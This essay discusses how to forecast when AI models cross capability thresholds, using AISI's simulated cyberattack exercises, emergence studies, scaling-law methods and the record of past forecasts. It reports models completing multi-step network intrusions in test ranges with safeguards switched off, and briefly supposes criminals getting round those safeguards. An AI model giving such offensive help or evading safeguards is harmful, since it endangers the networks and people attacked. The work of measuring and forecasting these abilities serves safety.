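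The simple formula fits this case only roughly. An average of 16 steps corresponds to about 95% reliability per step, so Opus 4.6 should have finished about two attempts in ten, but it finished none. An average of 22 steps corresponds to about 98%, so Mythos Preview should have finished between four and five attempts, but it finished three. Chance could explain both gaps, but another likely reason is that the later steps are harder. AISI estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours for the whole task but only 6 for the 22 steps completed in the earlier best attempt, an average of 16 minutes for each of those steps and 48 minutes for each of the remaining ten.

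The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI then built harder exercises. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. In December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* described a much sharper jump in performance on this exercise. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6 Astra completed it in all 11 attempts that ran to the end, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

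AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the exercise, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the speed of progress surprised AISI. A setup error made the exercise easier than intended by giving the models extra access to internal systems at the start. But if Sol had the same access, the error can't explain why the newer models did so much better.

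### When the ability itself leaps

An ability can also appear suddenly when a model learns the one skill it lacked for a task. Suppose a task needs five skills, and a model is 99% reliable at four of them but can't do the fifth, so it always fails. If it learns the fifth with 90% reliability, its success rate rises from zero to 86%. In the 32-step example, by contrast, every step improved a little.

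Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found missing pieces of this kind inside small language models. They examined models of five sizes, with ten training runs for each size and copies saved throughout training. On one task, continuing a repeated sequence, a model's probability of answering correctly stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy and the next. At the same point, the model learned certain attention patterns, which determine which earlier words it uses to predict the next one. It needed one to track the previous word and another to copy.

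The researchers then transferred attention patterns from the later copy of a model into the earlier one. Changing just 16 components gave the earlier copy most of the missing ability, which is good evidence that the patterns caused the leap. Larger models learned these patterns sooner and more reliably. But the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and the tasks required just one correct token, so the experiment doesn't show that complex skills such as hacking appear the same way.

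A missing skill can also hide the skills a model already has. In April 2026, Mythos Preview failed Cooling Tower, an AISI exercise about industrial control systems. It got stuck on the ordinary IT sections, so the failure didn't show that it was bad at the industrial ones. A month later, AISI reported that a newer version of the model had completed the exercise in 3 of 10 attempts.

New training methods can also produce sudden improvements. Sinha and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3, answering without written reasoning, couldn't complete four steps of their running-total task in one go, while R1, its reasoning version, completed more than 100. Extrapolating from earlier models can't predict this improvement, because none of them used the new method.

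Sometimes an existing model gains an ability because people use it differently. AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million increased performance by up to 59% and required no special skill from the user. In AISI's set of shorter hacking tasks, GPT-5.5 solved one of the longest on every attempt once AISI removed a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Better tools can have a similar effect, for example by letting a model run code whose output it previously had to work out itself. A model that falls below a threshold in testing may therefore cross it later without further training.

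### When the price falls below that of human work

Companies can ignore an AI system for years and then all switch to it within months, because it has become cheaper than paying people. Reliability affects this price as well as the cost of computing. If failed attempts are easy to spot and otherwise harmless, the cost of one success is:

cost per success = cost per attempt / success rate

Suppose each attempt by an AI system at the 32-step task costs $100, and a person would charge $300. With 90% reliability per step, a success costs about $2,900. At 95% it costs $516, and at 98% it costs $191. The AI system becomes cheaper than the person somewhere between 95% and 98%, so a small gain in reliability could change who does the work.

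The cost of completing a task can keep falling after the success rate reaches 100%. Mathur reports that the median cost of a successful run on Zero Energy was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, although both completed every uninterrupted attempt. AISI found that one model could discover a five-step security weakness for under £150 in tokens. Routine reviews would probably have missed it. At that price, it can be worthwhile for both attackers and defenders to search for flaws that nobody would have paid a specialist to look for.

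An ability can appear suddenly without having a sudden effect. AISI switched off the Astra models' cyber safeguards for its tests, so people using the public versions don't get the same help. If criminals found a way around those safeguards, the effect could increase suddenly even though the models hadn't improved.

### Why track both kinds of measure?

Relying on either continuous or threshold measures alone can be misleading. Continuous measures, such as average steps, time horizons and the ECI, can show that a model is approaching an ability it doesn't have yet. Threshold measures, such as full completions, show when a model can do something that matters.

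While a count of completions is still zero, it doesn't show whether a model is getting closer to success. Sol's results on Zero Energy would be the same whether it had failed at the start of every attempt or just before the end. The count is also uninformative at the top of the scale, where it doesn't distinguish the two Astra models.

A model's average number of completed steps doesn't show whether it ever finishes. A model that completed all 32 steps of TLO in three attempts out of ten, and no steps in the other seven, would average 9.6 steps. That is slightly below Opus 4.6's average at the smaller budget, although Opus 4.6 never finished. A model that always stopped one step short would average 31 steps and never complete an attack by itself.

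Continuous measures can also reach their ceiling when they are most needed. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Both estimates were useful warnings because they came before any model had completed TLO. But Mythos Preview then solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, so AISI could no longer measure the model's time horizon accurately.

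Testers could get more from both kinds of measure by recording where each attempt stops. If the stopping points are scattered, models are probably making occasional mistakes throughout, and completions should become more common as reliability improves. If nearly all attempts stop in the same place, one new skill could be enough to finish the task. Testers can check this by starting the model just after the obstacle. In April, for example, AISI could have started Mythos Preview beyond the IT sections of Cooling Tower to see whether the model could already do the rest.

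## Can anyone predict when a threshold will be crossed?

Forecasters can often tell whether an AI ability is months or years away, but they can't reliably name the month. Even if they knew exactly how fast models were improving, they would still have to guess how capable a model must be to do the task. Forecasts made a year ahead have missed in both directions, and people sometimes disagree afterwards about whether a model has crossed the threshold.

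### Where the error comes from

Suppose the best model scores 167 on an index that rises by 15 points a year, and a dangerous ability appears at 175, give or take 7.5. The central estimate is that models will have the ability in about six months. But if it appears at 167.5, they will have it in about two weeks, and if it appears at 182.5, they will need about a year. If the index rises by 29 points a year instead, the central estimate is about three months and the latest date in the range is about six months away.

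A forecast can be wrong even if it places the threshold correctly. The present level of capability is uncertain, partly because scores are noisy and companies have unreleased models, and the future rate of progress may differ from the past rate. Models with the same overall score also differ in particular skills, as GPT-6 Astra does in mathematics and software engineering, so a model may gain the ability at a score a few points below or above the threshold.

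The table shows how much each error moves the central date at 15 points a year. The error sizes are invented but plausible, and each is a 90% range.

| Source of error | Size | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the threshold | ±7.5 points | ±6 months |
| Present level | ±3 points | ±2.4 months |
| Scatter between models | ±3 points | ±2.4 months |
| Future rate | ±3 points a year | About ±1.3 months |

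If the errors are independent, we can combine them by adding their squares and taking the square root, which gives about ±7 months. Removing the last three errors would reduce this only to ±6 months. Knowing exactly where the threshold lies would reduce it to less than ±4 months.

For distant thresholds, error in the rate matters more because its effect grows over time. With these figures, the rate and the position of the threshold contribute equally to the error in the predicted date when the gap is about 37 points, or two and a half years. Beyond that, a better estimate of the rate improves the prediction more than a better estimate of the threshold's position.

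Researchers usually learn where a threshold lies only after models have crossed it. The threshold for AISI's Zero Energy exercise, for example, probably lies between GPT-5.6 Sol's ECI of about 162 and Astra's 166, because Astra could complete the exercise and Sol couldn't.

### Extending an index into the future

One way to predict when AI will reach a threshold on a task is to extrapolate a general measure of capability and convert the result into a score on that task. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods on 38 models, fitting each method to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones. The best method fitted a straight line to a weighted average of benchmark scores by release date, then used an S-curve to convert that average into a score on a particular benchmark. Its typical error was 8 percentage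 points, compared with 12.5 for predicting the benchmark score directly from the release date. Some of these tests looked only two months ahead, so the error could be much larger over a year.

The forecasts of January 2026 replaced the weighted average with Elo ratings, which were available for almost all the leading models. For comparison, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. RE-Bench consists of open-ended machine-learning problems, and a score of 1 matches human experts. Cybench is a set of tasks from professional hacking competitions.

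| Benchmark | Pimpale and colleagues | Median of the 421 forecasters | Result at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

The statistical method and the human forecasters made similar mistakes on the first two benchmarks, but the humans did much better on the third, RE-Bench. One reason is that the RE-Bench data came from tests in which METR had made little effort to get the best performance from the models. Pimpale and colleagues warned that this could make their forecast too low.

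Small errors in a score can lead to large errors in a predicted date. Pimpale and colleagues expected models to reach 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Gemini 3 Pro passed that score about a year before the central date, although it attempted only five of the seven tasks. The interval contained the actual date, but a range of almost eight years is little help in deciding when to have safeguards ready.

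Ho and colleagues looked further ahead, extending their index to October 2028 and converting the result into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. At their average rate of progress, going from the low end to the high end would take about 14 months. The meaning of "week" is also uncertain. Their formula gives roughly 1,900 hours for the predicted score, which is 11 weeks around the clock or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The 17-week forecast therefore seems to count nights and weekends. A reader who assumed 40-hour weeks would expect much shorter tasks.

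### Locating a threshold from weaker models

Other methods try to find the threshold before any model reaches it. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected standard benchmark scores for 77 public models and found that three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation. They then fitted an S-curve to predict performance on a harder task from those three numbers, using the 47 models with the least training compute, and tested it on the other 30.

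The method worked well on several tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, even when the weaker models scored only slightly above chance. It also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models that did much worse. As a stricter test, Ruan and colleagues published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The predictions they reported held up well.

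But this method works only once some models have begun to succeed at the harder task, and it needs a new model's benchmark scores to predict how that model will perform. It can therefore help locate a threshold on an index, but it doesn't predict when models will reach it.

If every model seems to score zero, testers can run far more attempts. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, had models keep trying each problem until they solved it, up to about 100,000 times. They could then measure success rates as low as 1 in 100,000, and found that on some tasks these rates followed a simple formula:

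success rate = exp(−c × size^(−α))

Here c and α are constants for the task. Suppose each fourfold increase in model size halves the term inside the exponential. Success rates at five successive sizes might then be 0.001%, 0.3%, 6%, 24% and 49%. A tester who gave each model 100 attempts would almost certainly see no successes from the smallest model and probably none from the next, although the second model's success rate is 300 times as high.

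Before training a 2.4-billion-parameter model, Hu and colleagues used smaller models to predict its programming score almost exactly. Their formula didn't fit other tasks, because performance on them improved faster and faster with size. The method also fails on multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses hide tiny improvements. It is expensive for long tasks, too. 100,000 attempts at $429 each, the median cost of a successful Astra run on Zero Energy, would cost about $43 million.

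*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a way to reduce the testing needed by predicting the results of up to about 1,000 attempts per problem from 100 or fewer. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Testers have to estimate p separately for each problem, because models with the same average p can solve different numbers of problems. A model that solves each of ten problems 1% of the time will solve about six of them within 100 attempts. A model that solves one of them 10% of the time and never solves the rest has the same average, but it will solve only one.

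### Giving a weak model extra training

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used extra training to reveal an ability early. They took copies of a 3-billion-parameter model saved at different stages of its training, all of which did little better than chance on the chosen tests. They then fine-tuned each copy on varying amounts of practice material. With more practice, the ability appeared in weaker copies. They described the shift with a formula:

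E = k × (ln D)^α + C

E is the pre-training loss at which scores start to rise, D is the number of practice examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Setting D to the small number of examples normally included in a model's prompt gives an estimate of when the ability will appear without fine-tuning. Models with 7 and 13 billion parameters were used to check this estimate.

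The method predicted when scores on the MMLU and GSM8K tests would start to rise, using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach that point. On two other tests, of common sense and grammar, it needed models trained with about half the required compute.

We can roughly convert these factors into time using the growth in effective compute. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in Anthropic's baseline, the longest warning (a factor of 4.3) is about eight months and the shortest (a factor of 1.9) is about three and a half months. If progress is twice as fast, both warnings halve. A nine-month process for writing safety rules would be too slow in every case.

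Snell and colleagues also forecast how large a LLaMA 2 model would have to be to start solving APPS, a difficult set of programming problems. Their central estimate was 325 billion parameters, but the largest LLaMA 2 had 70 billion, so they couldn't check it. They also doubted that fine-tuning on one task would work as well for agents, which have to combine many skills, as complex cyberattacks require.

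Later research gives more reasons for caution. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that realistic changes to the data, the task or the experimental setup can make a previously good formula stop working. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a count in which as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On some tasks, performance falls as models get larger, or falls and then rises. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) still describes reliable prediction of this kind as a challenge.

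According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, pre-training loss is more dependably related to ability, but only if the pre-training data stay the same. Developers often change their data between model generations. They also add more reinforcement learning, whose effects pre-training loss doesn't capture. A formula fitted to one generation may therefore fail on the next, which is the one people most want to forecast.

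### How good have forecasts been?

In August 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict AI's scores on several benchmarks. Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that they expected 12.7% by June 2022 on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, but the result was 50.3%. They expected 57% on MMLU, and the result was about 68%. The forecasters had considered scores that high very unlikely on both benchmarks. Progress was slower than they expected on an image recognition test that uses deliberately misleading images.

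MATH also shows how much a forecast's apparent accuracy can depend on a single release. Google's Minerva model raised the record from about 7% to 50.3% on the forecast date itself. If Google had published a day later, the forecasters would have looked slightly too optimistic instead of far too pessimistic. They would still have been wrong about the following years, because they hadn't expected a score of about 50% until 2025.

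Some forecasters did better in the next round. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better than he did, but the professional forecasters' predictions for MMLU were again far too low. In a separate tournament, generalist forecasters with strong track records initially put their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 at 55%, but models had reached 69.6% by June 2023.

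A larger set of questions gives less reason to expect errors always to go in the same direction. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examined 111 questions on AI progress, 69 of which had clear answers by June 2023. An earlier analysis of 64 resolved questions, which Prieto cites, found only weak, inconclusive evidence of bias.

The forecasts for 2025 were good on some benchmarks and poor on others. The median forecaster expected 40% on FrontierMath, and the result was 40.7%. The errors on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified look more serious when converted to the S-curve's units. Models improved almost twice as much as forecasters expected on Cybench, and about half as much as expected on SWE-bench Verified, counting from o3's score of 71.7%. Flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified may explain part of that shortfall, although Epoch AI doubted it.

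Forecasters did worse on questions about the world outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, about half of the $30.4 billion the companies reached. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and all three ratings went up.

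Half of these forecasters expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so even people who expect rapid progress can underestimate it. Those who expected such machines sooner scored about the same on the survey's short-term forecasts as those who expected them later.

Several specialists underestimated progress again in 2026. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, well below METR's later estimate of about 2 for Anthropic. But METR's range starts at 1.3, so Greenblatt may have been nearly right. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a January forecast of the year's time horizon that its author already considered too conservative by early March.

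*AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, has been too slow in one respect and too fast in another. Zvi thinks the pace of research at Anthropic doubled several months earlier than the scenario projected. But Naam calculates that the scenario overstated the length of real research tasks that AI can complete by more than a hundredfold. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a factor of 100 is about two years of progress. Part of that gap comes from comparing experts' working times with newcomers', and the scenario described a fast takeoff, so it shouldn't count as a simple failed prediction. Still, a forecaster can underestimate the pace of research while overestimating how useful the results will be.

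### Why is it hard to tell that a model has crossed a threshold?

Many thresholds have vague definitions. Under OpenAI's framework at the start of the 2025 survey, a model reached the "high" level for weapons risk if it helped experts develop a new kind of threat or gave people with basic training "meaningfully improved assistance" in creating a known one. Many forecasters focused on new threats and gave too little weight to the second condition. Even after the survey ended, Epoch AI wrote only that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar". OpenAI also removed persuasion from the framework during the year, so nobody could score the forecasts about it.

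Simple-sounding milestones can be ambiguous too. Planned Obsolescence predicted that AI wouldn't be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026, then concluded after a wave of new proofs that the prediction had failed. On closer inspection, it was less clear whether it had. A prediction like this has to specify whether a journal must accept the paper and how much of the work people may do.

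Some tests can only rule an ability out. Testers might give a model an easier version of a dangerous task because the real one would be too slow, expensive or risky to test. If the model fails despite a serious effort to help it succeed, it probably can't do the real task, but passing doesn't show that it can. Suppose the easier task becomes possible at 165 on an index and the dangerous one at 175. At 15 points a year, developers would spend eight months unable to rule the ability out or show that it exists. Anthropic faced similar uncertainty before it declared that its threshold for automated research had been met.

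Testers can also miss an ability through weak elicitation, which means failing to draw out what a model can do. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple set of programming tools and a limit of 50 messages, and it scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified. The best public system using the same model scored 62.2%. The researchers forecast that systems with well-designed tools would reach 90% around March 2026, while those with simple tools would not until January 2028. The choice of tools moved the predicted date by almost two years, far more than the other errors in the worked example.

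Fine-tuning makes the question harder still. Snell and colleagues don't know whether it gives a model a new ability or brings out one the model already had. For safety, that distinction may matter less than who can fine-tune the model. If anyone can download it, attackers can train it further, so testers should measure what it can do after fine-tuning. If it stays on the developer's servers with fine-tuning switched off, a test of the original version better reflects what users can get it to do.

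It's often more accurate to record a threshold crossing as a range, from the last model that failed a thorough test to the first that passed. If testers later improve their tools, they can retest older models and may find that one already had the ability.

### What would a usable forecast look like?

A usable forecast gives the probability of crossing the threshold by each of several dates, instead of naming a single date. In the worked example, we can combine the errors in the threshold, the level and the scatter, assume they follow a bell curve, and calculate the chance that a model has the ability by each date.

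| Future rate | Already | Within 3 months | Within 6 months | Within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points a year | 6% | 21% | 46% | 91% |
| 29 points a year | 6% | 44% | 89% | Over 99% |
| Equal chance of each | 6% | 33% | 68% | 95% |

The table shows a one-in-three chance that the ability arrives within three months, even though the faster rate is no more likely than the slower one. Someone who read only the central estimate of six months might put off acting. The table also shows a small chance that an existing model already has the ability, which is a reason to test again with better tools.

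A forecast needs a clear test of whether the threshold has been crossed. For cyberattack capability, the test could require a model to complete a named exercise in at least three of ten attempts, with a limit of 100 million tokens and the best available tools, as judged by an outside tester. Forecasters should specify whether unreleased and fine-tuned models count, and set a fallback in case the test turns out to be faulty, as SWE-bench Verified did. They can then publish their probabilities in advance and check over many questions whether events they call 20% likely happen about 20% of the time.

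Developers also need a warning sign well before the threshold. If safeguards take nine months and the index rises by 15 points a year, the warning has to come at least 11 points before the earliest plausible threshold. In the example, that threshold is 167.5, so the warning should come at about 156. The best model is now at 167 and passed 156 almost nine months ago. If the index rose by 29 points a year, the warning would have to come at about 146.

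If developers start preparing at 156 but the ability doesn't appear until 182.5, their safeguards will be ready a year too soon at the slower rate. They can reduce that waste by starting with cheap preparations at 156 and adding a second sign based on the task itself, such as one success in a thousand attempts or a success after fine-tuning. This second sign may come too late for slow preparations such as legislation, but it doesn't require a correct guess about where the threshold lies on the index.
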